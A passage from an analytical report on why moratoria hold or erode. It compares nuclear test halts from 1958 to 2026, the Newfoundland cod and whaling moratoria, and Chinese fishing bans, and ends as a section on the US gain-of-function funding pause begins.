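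Preparation during the halt is better documented than pressure. The estimate describes contingency work at the Soviet test site going back many months. An American official record, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, dates the heavy build-up in the Soviet north only from July 1961, but treats it as obvious that the Soviets had worked hard on weapon designs since 1958. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said in the same discussion that his greatest worry about a treaty was that it would not stop the Soviets from preparing another test series. The halt banned explosions but left the parties free to design new bombs and prepare a site for testing them.

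The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many in two years as the atmospheric tests that they and Britain had carried out in the six years before the halt. The halt may therefore have postponed more testing than it prevented. The United States carried out an underground test within about two weeks of the Soviet resumption but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. Kennedy then rejected another moratorium without inspections. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that he did so partly because he thought scientists could not be expected to keep preparing for tests that might never happen. If he was right, a country gradually loses its ability to resume testing during a halt, and loses it faster if its scientists can leave for other work.

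Britain's experience suggests that a few years without tests do not always create a demand for them. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, which draws on government archives, finds that Britain was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither its armed forces nor its atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. Britain agreed to test in Nevada and to lend the Americans Christmas Island mainly to support the United States, though ministers found it convenient to call this a technical necessity. Many British scientists were also working on how to detect tests and verify a ban.

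Moore's finding is a reason for some caution about the technical motives in the American estimate, since governments may cite technical needs when their reasons are political. But Britain was also the party with the least to gain from testing. A 1958 agreement gave it access to American weapon designs, so it could keep its arsenal up to date with fewer tests of its own, and three years of abstention had not given it a strong need to test. The finding shows that pressure to resume depends on what a country needs from testing, so the pressure in Moscow and Washington could still have been real.

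### A narrower ban that lasted

After 1961 the powers tried again for a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. The usual American demand fell from 20 inspections a year to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev would accept no more than 3. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

So the negotiators banned only the tests they could detect without inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but permits them underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have persuaded the Senate to reject the treaty. They accepted it on condition that the government met their requirements for further testing and improved its monitoring of the Soviets.

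None of the three original parties has returned to atmospheric testing in the 63 years since. The ban survived even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Underground tests cost more, but they gave the weapons laboratories most of what they wanted, and they became routine. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and it lasted partly because the parties had to give up so little.

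In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but measurement was again a problem, and distrust and accusations of cheating kept the treaty from entering into force until 1990. In the meantime each side carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to the German research institute SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026).

### Two halts that began alone

On 6 August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests until the end of the year and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that it needed to test and could not verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the halt several times anyway, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt. In December 1986 the Soviet government announced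 that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. That test came on 3 February 1987, and the Soviets followed on 26 February, nearly nineteen months after they had stopped.

Time mattered to this halt because each American test added to what the Soviets were giving up. But the halt was fragile from the first day because the United States did not stop testing in return. In the incentive model, the halt's continuing value to the Soviet Union was close to zero. Better monitoring could not save it. American scientists could confirm that the Soviets had stopped, but this did not persuade the American government to stop too.

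President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, at first for that year only, and then kept extending the suspension. Jacques Chirac succeeded him in May 1995 and announced a month later that France would carry out a final series of up to eight tests. The first took place on 5 September, despite protests around the Pacific. The halt had lasted three years and five months, and Chirac's election was the most obvious reason it ended.

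Chirac's government said it broke the halt because it needed tests to validate a new warhead and collect data for simulating explosions, so that France could then stop testing for good. France stopped after six tests, signed the comprehensive test ban treaty in September 1996, and later dismantled its test site in the Pacific.

### The halt since the 1990s

The present halt began at different times in different countries. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. In 1992 the American Congress imposed a temporary moratorium that allowed up to fifteen more tests. President Clinton chose not to conduct any, and the moratorium became permanent in 1996. It included a clause, which SWP describes as still in force, that allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North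 Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but successive American presidents did not invoke the clause.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatories, but it can enter into force only when all 44 states it lists have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Some senators doubted that the American arsenal would stay reliable without tests or that anyone could verify Chinese and Russian compliance.

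Most of the treaty's monitoring network has been built regardless. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 now operate, and they detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and it picked up all six North Korean tests, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs it. The network that the Geneva scientists envisaged in 1958 would have missed a tenth of underground explosions of about 5,000 tonnes. A country that secretly tests below 500 tonnes can still learn something. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences, which found that tests under 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve some warhead designs. The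 network therefore restricts the most useful kinds of cheating but leaves room for less useful ones.

Meanwhile the nuclear powers have developed substitutes for nuclear explosions. The treaty permits "subcritical" experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has carried out 34 of these since 1992 and plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Each releases about as much nuclear energy as a tenth of a milligram of TNT. Scientists use the results, along with X-ray and laser experiments and records of old tests, to check computer models of how warheads behave. Since 2003 the heads of the weapons laboratories and of Strategic Command have certified every year that the arsenal is sound.

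These methods are expensive, with SWP putting American spending on the programme at $10 billion to $16 billion a year, but they reduce what a country gains by testing. SWP argues that explosions mainly showed that a weapon worked, whereas modern methods help to explain why it works, and that no unresolved problem urgently requires an underground test. Advocates of testing reply that the plutonium in the warheads is ageing, that new weapons are coming, and that the models still depend on Cold War data. If the advocates are right, these methods will become less useful as the halt goes on.

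Substitutes also work better for some countries than for others. The United States carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715. China carried out 45, with poorer instruments, so it has much less data for its models. The countries that have tested openly since 1996 all had almost no data of their own when they did so. India had tested once before 1998, and Pakistan and North Korea had never tested before their own series.

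### Threats and accusations, 2023 to 2026

The halt has come under more strain in the past three years than at any time since it began. According to SWP, Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, while it was fighting in Ukraine, to match the United States, which has never ratified. In October 2025 President Trump wrote that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (*A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025) point out that the order followed Russian trials of a missile and an underwater drone, which involved no nuclear explosion, and that the Department of Energy is responsible for explosive tests. The energy secretary soon played the order down. Lederer reported that Russia also threatened to resume testing.

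In February 2026 the United States made its most specific accusation yet, that China had carried out a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and had decoupled it, meaning muffled it in an underground cavity. The main public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw of the State Department as seeing "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but an explosion. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

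Seismologists have been more cautious. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, could neither confirm nor refute the claim. It found that the waves could be consistent with an explosion, but that an earthquake can look similar when the data come mostly from one good station. The CTBTO (2026) recorded two tiny events twelve seconds apart, far below the size at which it can identify a cause.

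SWP draws a firmer conclusion from the evidence. It thinks the second signal could be the cavity collapsing after the blast. The American estimate of the apparent yield is 10 tonnes, and decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tonnes, which is too large for a permitted experiment. But this calculation assumes a decoupled explosion, which is the point in dispute. The CTBTO also places the two events about 60 kilometres apart. A blast and the collapse of its cavity should be in the same place, although the location errors could be very large for signals this faint.

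Other attempts to settle the question have not succeeded. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images from March and late June 2020 and saw no significant change around the northern tunnels, though a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of seismic data from the surrounding region with a more sensitive method and found 30 small events, most at times and places that suggest mining. He does not conclude whether the alleged test took place. He calculates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide an explosion of roughly a kiloton, but adds that radioactive gas might leak out and reveal it.

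If China did test in secret, the halt has eroded without collapsing. The accusation itself suggests that the norm against testing still has some force. American officials say China hid the test because it knew that testing would break its commitments, and Trump justified his order by pointing to what others were doing. Finnemore and Sikkink propose looking for evidence of a norm in the excuses people make for breaking it, and by that standard the ban on testing survives. Small secret tests could still erode it, and governments have never agreed on exactly what counts as a test.

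No state had openly resumed testing, according to the latest reports available in December 2026. In September, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests in 2026, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. In October he said that nobody was openly violating the treaty. In November the CTBTO rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), that Russian experts were taking part and that it worried him when states considered a return to testing.

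Resuming nuclear tests would take the United States longer than it did in 1961. Under a Clinton-era directive, it could carry out a basic test within six to ten months, a fully instrumented one within two to three years, and tests for a new weapon within about five years. Construction at the American, Russian and Chinese test sites may be shortening such delays. Outside observers have difficulty telling whether a site is preparing for permitted experiments or for a real test.

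### Age, monitoring or substitutes

| Halt | Length | Terms | Monitoring | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958 | About 6 months | Unilateral | Rivals' own instruments | Rush of tests before the joint halt |
| Three powers, 1958–61 | 2 years 10 months | American pledge of one year, then informal | Each side's own instruments | Soviet resumption during the Berlin crisis |
| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | Nearly 19 months | Unilateral, with repeated extensions | Rivals' own instruments, then American seismometers near the site | The United States kept testing |
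| France, 1992–95 | 3 years 5 months | Unilateral, with repeated extensions | Other countries' instruments | A new president ordered a last series |
| Main nuclear powers, since 1996 | 30 years | Treaty signed but not in force | International network | Still standing |

The five test halts are weak evidence that the risk of collapse rises with time. One ended in its first year, one in its second, one in its third and one in its fourth. The hazard (the chance that a surviving halt ends that year) rose from 20% to 25%, 33% and 50% only because fewer halts were left each year. It then fell to zero for 26 years. The French case also overlaps with the start of the present halt, and an analyst could reasonably count it as an early defection from that halt.

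The long-surviving halt is evidence that the risk of collapse does not rise rapidly in every halt. If its yearly risk had started at 2% and risen by two percentage points a year, its chance of lasting thirty years would have been less than one in 100,000. With a constant yearly risk of 2%, the chance is about 55%, and with a risk that started at 2% and rose by a fifth of a point a year, it is about 22%. One surviving case therefore cannot rule out a slow rise.

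Events seem to have ended the halts more than age did. The Soviet halt of 1985 ended when a condition Moscow had announced in advance was met, and the French halt ended after a change of president. The 1958 halt best fits the view that halts weaken with time, because there is evidence of growing pressure as well as a crisis. Even so, it outlasted the formal American pledge, the first test by a country outside the halt, and the U-2 affair. Rivals' conduct mattered throughout. A halt that only one side kept did not last, and when the Soviets resumed testing in 1961, the Americans followed within weeks. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a broad expectation that other countries would match a new American test today and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

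Age is a poor explanation for the present halt's survival, because little more than three years after the treaty's adoption the halt had already withstood the Indian and Pakistani tests and the Senate's rejection of the treaty. Habit may have strengthened it since, as the settling-in view predicts, and the decline of open testing after 2017 would fit that. But the habit formed under conditions that set this halt apart from earlier ones from the start.

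Substitutes for testing explain more of the pattern than monitoring does. Every country has faced the same monitoring network and the same ageing treaty since 1996, yet the ones that tested openly were those with the least data to put into a computer model. France's last test series also fits, as does the choice of China as the main suspect. The accusation against Russia fits less well, given its 715 tests. Monitoring did not deter North Korea, whose leaders announced their tests. It matters more for governments that want to keep the halt as long as their rivals do, because it lets them dismiss most rumours of cheating. It can't do this reliably for explosions too small for the network to detect, as the dispute over 2020 shows.

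A serious alternative explanation is that the Cold War ended just as the substitutes and the treaty arrived. Without an arms race, the main powers had few new warheads to test. The record so far is not enough to separate these causes, but the next decade might provide the evidence. China's arsenal has grown from about 300 warheads to 600 in recent years, and SWP cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in early 2026. If demand for new warheads returns and the halt still holds, it will be much harder to argue that the halt lasted only because nobody wanted to test.

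## Does economic pressure build or fade? Fishing and whaling moratoria

A fishing ban can take away the income of whole towns overnight, while a nuclear test ban deprives a small number of laboratories of work they want to do. If lost income makes a halt harder to keep with each year, fisheries are therefore a good place to look for the effect. The data are also better, because governments count the catch every year, and the catch taken during a closure is close to a direct measure of how far the ban has eroded.

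### Canada's northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when European trawlers were working the offshore grounds, and fell to 139,000 tonnes by 1978. In 1977 Canada declared a fishing zone reaching 200 miles from its coast, which kept out most foreign boats, but Canadian trawlers soon replaced them and catches rose again. In 1988 and 1989 scientists realised that they had overestimated the stock for several years. Quotas came down too slowly and the sea turned unusually cold, as Lilly, Brattey and colleagues recount in *Évaluation du stock de morue (Gadus morhua) dans les divisions 2J3KL* (2005). In July 1992 the federal government halted cod fishing for two years.

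The northern cod moratorium put more than 30,000 people out of work, according to The Conversation's *The federal government has lifted the moratorium on Northern cod fishing*, and the province eventually lost a tenth of its population as young people left to find jobs. Despite the job losses, the government extended the moratorium indefinitely in 1994, which suggests that lost income alone isn't enough to end a halt early. Reopening the fishery would have brought little gain because the stock had kept shrinking after fishing stopped. A decade later, offshore survey catches were still below 2% of their 1980s level.

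Compensation also helped. In May 1994 the government began a five-year programme, TAGS, that paid an income to fishers and fish-plant workers. Officials also wanted to halve the industry's capacity, and forecast that 10% of recipients would drop out voluntarily each year. A 1997 audit, *The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy*, found that 0.5% had done so in almost three years. The government bought out only 478 licence holders, and 333 fishers and crew members retired early. In August 1996 officials abandoned retraining and every other measure for moving people into new work, because they needed the money for income support.

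People had good reasons to stay. The median income in the programme's first full year was 14,721 Canadian dollars, almost exactly the same as before the closure. Many recipients lived in small, isolated places with few other jobs, and those the government counted as the core of the future industry could hope to fish again. The payments made the halt easier to live with, but they also kept thousands of people waiting for it to end.

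Many of those who stayed in fishing switched to other species. Shrimp quotas rose dramatically in the late 1990s, a new fleet of small trawlers joined the shrimp fishery in 1997, and snow crab became a major source of income. Even in 2025, with the cod fishery open again, cod made up only 6% of the value of the province's landings, according to the Government of Canada's *Northern Cod* (2026). The loss that made the halt so painful in 1992 therefore shrank over time, partly because people left and partly because those who stayed no longer depended on cod.

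### What happened when the fish came back

Some cod had survived in the bays. Lilly and colleagues estimate that the spawning stock along the central part of the coast grew from 10,000 tonnes in 1995 to 22,000 in 1998. That year the government allowed boats under 65 feet to fish for cod inshore. TAGS also ended in 1998, earlier than planned, so lost income may have contributed to the decision.

The new fishery's quota for 2002 was 5,600 tonnes, according to Lilly, Shelton and colleagues in *An assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (2003). That was about 2% of a typical annual catch in the 1980s, but the stock was also small. In 2001 and 2002, fishing killed about 35% of the cod along the central coast each year, and by 2003 the spawning stock there was down to 7,000 tonnes. The government closed the fishery again.

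That second closure fits poorly with the view that halts weaken over time. Officials tightened the halt when it was almost eleven years old, after the compensation had ended, because the stock had fallen. They had likewise loosened it earlier when the stock rose.

Some fishing continued under the stricter rules. In 2004 each fisher could keep up to 2,000 pounds (907 kilograms) of cod caught while fishing for other species. Many went out for winter flounder and took much or all of their cod allowance, often landing far more cod than flounder. The total cod catch was small, at about 640 tonnes including scientific surveys but not poaching, which nobody had measured. Foreign trawlers just outside the 200-mile limit also had little to catch, and reported between 20 and 80 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2003.

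From 2006, the government again allowed small inshore and recreational fisheries. The later figures below come from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026).

| Year | Reported catch (tonnes) | State of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 640 | Accidental catch and surveys only |
| 2015 | 4,436 | Small inshore fishery |
| 2016 | 10,107 | Small inshore fishery |
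| 2019 | 10,503 | Small inshore fishery |
| 2023 | 13,083 | Small inshore fishery |
| 2024 | 15,705 | Commercial fishery reopens in June |
| 2025 | 28,245 (provisional) | Commercial fishery |

Most of the increase in the catch before 2024 reflected growth in the stock rather than steady erosion of the halt. The spawning stock grew strongly from 2010 to 2016, and the catch more than doubled in the last year of that growth. The stock then stayed level until 2024, and the catch rose by less than 4% a year on average between 2016 and 2023. Fishing has removed less than about 5% of older cod a year since 2004. By that measure, the halt still held after thirty years, although boats were landing about twenty times as much as in 2004.

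The slow rise in the catch after 2016 gives the wearing-out view some support, because the stock was no longer growing. The true rise may have been larger, because the reported catch leaves out recreational fishing. Recreational fishers took an estimated 1,900 tonnes a year between 2006 and 2019. Scientists calculated this from the tags that fishers send back, but they have had no reliable estimate since 2020 because fishers have returned fewer tags than the size of the catch would suggest. Fisheries and Oceans Canada has not found out why.

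### A halt that ended on a new definition

On 26 June 2024 the federal fisheries minister, Diane Lebouthillier, ended the moratorium and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, 2024). But Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod Stock Assessment to 2024* put the spawning stock at the same level as in 2016.

The benchmark had changed. Canadian rules class a stock as "critical" if its spawning biomass falls below a limit, and scientists had revised both their model of the cod stock and the limit. The fact sheet *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod* gives the old limit as about 790,000 tonnes. The ratio that government scientists published in 2026 implies a new limit of about 238,000 tonnes. Under the old limit, today's stock of roughly 540,000 tonnes would still be critical.

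There is a scientific case for the lower limit. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and have never fully recovered, so these waters may no longer support as many cod as they once did. In 2005 Lilly and colleagues expected a limit above 300,000 tonnes. The current stock would be above a limit of that size, though estimates from different models are hard to compare. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy* reports that experts still disagree about the benchmarks. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that its view of the stock has tended to improve more than the change in biomass alone would justify.

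Officials had advised the minister to keep the small fishery at 13,000 tonnes for another year, as Dean-Simmons reported in *Canada's fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal* (2024). Political advisers in the minister's office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory", according to National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*. The province's fisheries minister later complained to a parliamentary committee that the 32-year moratorium had ended because of a single word in the plan, which now called the fishery "commercial" (openparliament.ca).

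FFAW-Unifor, the union that represents the province's fish harvesters, tried to stop the reopening. It applied for an injunction in July 2024 and accused the minister of negligence, as it explained in *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024). Under the moratorium, small inshore boats had nearly all of the permitted catch to themselves. The commercial fishery also admitted large Canadian and European trawlers, which the conservation group Oceans North criticised in *Northern Cod Decision Repeats Mistakes of the Past* (2024). The exemption for small boats had weakened the moratorium, but it also gave the fishers who used it a reason to defend what remained of it.

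Quotas have risen quickly since. The Canadian quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. The Government of Canada's *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador* (2025) explained that the stock had been stable since 2017 but was larger than scientists had thought. Foreign fleets received another 2,000 tonnes to catch outside Canadian waters, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern Cod reopening of commercial fishery (2J3KL)*. In June 2026 the government raised the Canadian quota to 59,000 tonnes and called the stock healthy for the first time since 1992 (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). By then the stock had started growing again, by about 60% in two years.

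Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts the total catch from all sources at more than 65,000 tonnes. The government's projections give a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if fishing is at about that level, compared with 21% if there is none.

The value of the catch is growing faster than the quota. The Government of Canada valued the 2025 landings at 75 million dollars and expects up to 200 million in 2026 if markets are favourable. About 1,175 fishing businesses took part in 2025, landing cod worth an average of about 64,000 dollars each before costs. At the upper estimate for 2026, the same number of businesses would average about 170,000 dollars. Another closure now would cost the fleet far more than keeping the old one did.

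### Whaling: a zero quota with legal exits

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, voted in 1982 to set all commercial quotas to zero from the 1985/86 season. It promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and to consider new quotas. A member could still hunt whales legally if it formally objected to the decision, issued "special permits" to kill whales for research, or left the IWC.

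Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium and kept whaling. Japanese and Soviet fleets killed 4,969 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1985/86 and the same number the following season, according to the IWC's *Total catches*. The combined catch under objections and special permits fell from more than 6,000 whales in 1986 to 348 in 1988.

Enforcement accounts for much of that fall. It came from the United States because the IWC could not punish anyone. American officials threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew its objection. Its catch fell from 2,769 whales in 1986 to 241 in 1988. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* attributes Norway's pause to a similar threat against its seafood exports. The Soviet Union kept its objection but stopped whaling in 1987, which accounts for half the total fall. The United States had already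 cut Soviet fishing rights over whaling, though the cost of running an old Antarctic fleet probably mattered too.

The threat against Japan worked only once. American boats were taking over the fishing grounds, and within a few years there was no foreign quota left to withdraw. In the incentive model, the penalty had shrunk early in the halt.

| Year | Norway | Japan | Iceland | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
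| 1988 | 29 | 241 | 78 | 348 |
| 1991 | 0 | 288 | 0 | 288 |
| 1995 | 218 | 540 | 0 | 758 |
| 2000 | 487 | 532 | 0 | 1,019 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,243 | 39 | 1,921 |
| 2010 | 468 | 445 | 208 | 1,121 |
| 2014 | 736 | 196 | 161 | 1,093 |
| 2018 | 454 | 640 | 152 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 581 | 270 | 148 | 999 |

The table adds up the IWC's figures for whales killed under objections, reservations and special permits, and in Japan's commercial hunt after Japan left the IWC. It counts each Antarctic season in the year the season began and excludes the hunts that the IWC allows indigenous communities.

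For its first two decades, the moratorium eroded much as the wearing-out view predicts. The catch was nearly seven times as large in 2005 as in 1991. But it fell by more than a third within the next five years and has never returned to its peak.

The missed deadline of 1990 helped start the rise. The IWC's scientists developed a method for calculating safe quotas, and the commission accepted it in 1994, but its members never agreed to use it. Iceland left in 1992, and Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993 under the objection it had never withdrawn. Both argued that the commission did not intend to allow whaling again, whatever the state of the stocks. The timing fits the view that broken promises end halts, although Norway also had a new estimate showing that minke whales were plentiful.

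Iceland had not lodged an objection to the moratorium but still got round it. It killed about 90 whales a year under special permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's campaigning report *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). It rejoined the IWC in 2002 with a "reservation" declaring that it did not accept the moratorium, and resumed commercial hunting in 2006.

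### The court and the exit

Japan killed about 17,600 whales under special permits over three decades and sold the meat. The permits were an exemption meant for science, but they supported a whole fleet. Exemptions in research funding raise a similar question.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled by twelve votes to four in March 2014 that the permits for Japan's Antarctic whaling programme were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, but returned a year later with a redesigned programme and killed 335 minke whales, more than the 251 it had taken in the last season before the ruling. The new target was well below the old one of about 850, but Japan had not come near the old target for years. The judgment therefore had little lasting effect on the number of whales killed.

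In 2019 Japan, the largest remaining whaling country, left the International Whaling Commission, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Although Japan had openly abandoned the moratorium, its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to 270 in 2022. While it was a member, Japan had paid for expensive Antarctic voyages partly to defend a right to hunt there. By Japan's last years as a member, the moratorium may have been sustaining more Japanese whaling than the market would have supported.

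### Falling demand or enforcement?

Enforcement did more than lack of demand to reduce whaling in the 1980s, when American threats coincided with the steepest fall in the catch, but lack of demand better explains why whaling stayed small once the threats had gone. Norway is the clearest case. The United States considered sanctions when Norway resumed hunting in 1993 but did not impose them, and the Norwegian catch quadrupled in five years. It then stopped growing, averaging 578 whales a year from 1998 to 2002 and 509 from 2018 to 2022, even though no international penalty was in force. In 2018 the government set a quota of 1,278 whales, and whalers caught 454. Statista notes that the catch has stayed below the quota even though the state supports the industry.

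Iceland's fin whaling company sells mainly to Japan. It hunted in only seven of the fourteen years from 2009 to 2022, and took between 125 and 155 fin whales in each of those seven years. Iceland's legal position did not change during this period, so changes in the Japanese market and the company's plans are more likely to explain the gaps than anything the IWC did.

Annual whale meat consumption in Japan fell from more than 200,000 tonnes in the early 1960s, when the meat was a cheap source of protein, to only a few thousand tonnes by the 2010s. Demand was already falling before the moratorium, as other meat became affordable. The moratorium probably sped this up, because a generation grew up seldom eating whale. If so, the halt helped weaken the demand that might have ended it, as the settling-in view predicts.

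Catches depend on more than demand. Japan's Antarctic catch dropped from 866 whales in 2005/06 to 103 in 2012/13, and Japanese officials blamed the activist group Sea Shepherd, whose ships obstructed the hunt. This private obstruction may have saved more whales in those years than either the IWC or the court did.

Minke whales are abundant in the North Atlantic, but a recovered stock creates economic pressure only if people want to buy the catch. Cod sold as soon as boats could land it, and cod exports doubled in value in 2025.

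### China: fishers moved off the water

In January 2021 China began a ten-year ban on fishing in the Yangtze, its main tributaries and the large lakes connected to it. The government resettled about 231,000 fishers and took about 111,000 boats out of use. Canada had paid most of its fishers to wait, whereas China aimed to leave no fleet that could return. China also gave up relatively little, because the river's annual catch had already fallen from more than 400,000 tonnes in the 1950s to below 100,000, and fish farms supplied far more.

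Counts of illegal fishing cases don't reliably show whether such a ban is weakening, because they depend on how hard the police look. If poachers commit 10,000 offences every year and the share that the police catch rises from 10% to 20%, recorded cases double although compliance has not changed. China greatly expanded its patrols and camera surveillance when the ban began, so an early rise in cases would not show that the ban was weakening, and a later fall could mean either fewer poachers or less diligent patrols. Cases per hour of patrol would be a better measure, as would the black-market price of wild river fish.

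China's summer fishing closures offer a more direct test of duration, because the government has lengthened them several times. The South China Sea closure lasted two months when it began in 1999, two and a half from 2009 and three and a half from 2017. The government probably wouldn't have kept extending it if each extension had led to mass defiance. However, satellite tracking and penalties changed over the same years, so the dates alone can't show how much harder the extra weeks were to enforce. The boats also return to sea every August, so the lost income stops building up. The fleet is still intact, and all of it starts fishing the protected stock at once.

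### When pressure fades and when it grows

Lost income creates pressure to lobby for reopening and pressure to cheat, and the two can move in opposite directions. Lobbying depends on how many people still expect to gain from reopening, so it fades as they retire, move away or find other work. The incentive to cheat is what a single boat can earn from an illegal trip, less the expected penalty. It grows as the stock recovers, regardless of how many other boats have left, and may grow faster when fewer boats are competing for the fish.

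The audit of Canada's compensation programme gives a rough idea of how much departures matter. Suppose the profit each boat could make by fishing rises 10% a year as the stock recovers, and total pressure to reopen is this profit multiplied by the number of people waiting. If 10% of them leave each year, as officials forecast, the pressure after ten years is 10% lower than at the start. If they leave at the rate the auditors found, under 0.2% a year, it is about two and a half times as high as at the start. The reward for one poacher grows 2.6-fold in both cases. Leaving the programme is not quite the same as leaving the industry, but the two rates are so far apart that this hardly affects the comparison.

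Economic pressure therefore fades when the people and equipment that did the work disappear, or when buyers lose interest. It grows when the forbidden work becomes more valuable during the halt and enough people can still do it. Both forces acted in Newfoundland, where the number of people fishing shrank but the stock eventually began to recover, and the government loosened the halt in steps. Demand for whale products never returned. Pressure can also be absent because no industry has formed yet, as in the central Arctic Ocean, where an agreement keeps out fleets that have never fished there.

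A halt that protects a living stock is unusual because its success makes breaking it more profitable. The size of the stock is therefore a better guide to the pressure to break the halt than the halt's age, since cod took two decades to recover and some fish need only a few years. Officials can also measure the stock in advance. The Yangtze fishing ban will test this before it expires at the end of 2030. Few of the resettled fishers are likely to be demanding their boats back by then, but if the fish have recovered, poachers should be catching more on each trip.

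## Do exemptions empty a halt from within? The gain-of-function funding pause

Fishing moratoria loosened mostly through quotas and permits that outsiders could count. A halt on research can loosen less visibly, when an official decides that an experiment is too urgent to stop or falls outside the halt. The United States has halted or restricted gain-of-function research on viruses several times since 2012, and enough of the paperwork is public to trace how officials decided which experiments could continue.

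In *gain-of-function* research, scientists alter an organism to give it a new ability or strengthen an existing one. The dispute is about a small part of this research, in which they make a virus more transmissible or more harmful to learn how a pandemic might start. Supporters expect this work to improve vaccines and disease surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025). Opponents think the possible benefits are too small to justify the risk of causing a pandemic by accident.

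### From a voluntary stop to a funding pause

In 2011 scientists disclosed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu studies. Early the next year, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they kept to the agreement for about a year, until January 2013, and the American government published new rules for risky research the following month. The stop lasted about six times as long as announced, although no authority had ordered it or could have punished anyone for breaking it.

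The government imposed the next halt itself, after safety lapses at its own laboratories. In June 2014, as many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were exposed to anthrax, and a few weeks later staff at another agency found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Neither incident involved gain-of-function work. On 17 October, the White House paused new federal funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.

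The pause was a condition on federal funding and did not make the research illegal. The U.S. Government (2014) encouraged researchers without federal funding to stop as well. It required work under federal contracts to stop, but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause. However, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also withheld continuation funding, so a grant holder who carried on would eventually run out of money.

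NIH let laboratories move their money to experiments the pause didn't cover. Two flu projects did this, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the health department's preparedness office. This probably reduced the pressure to end the pause, since scientists could keep their staff and equipment.

### Seven exemptions in two months

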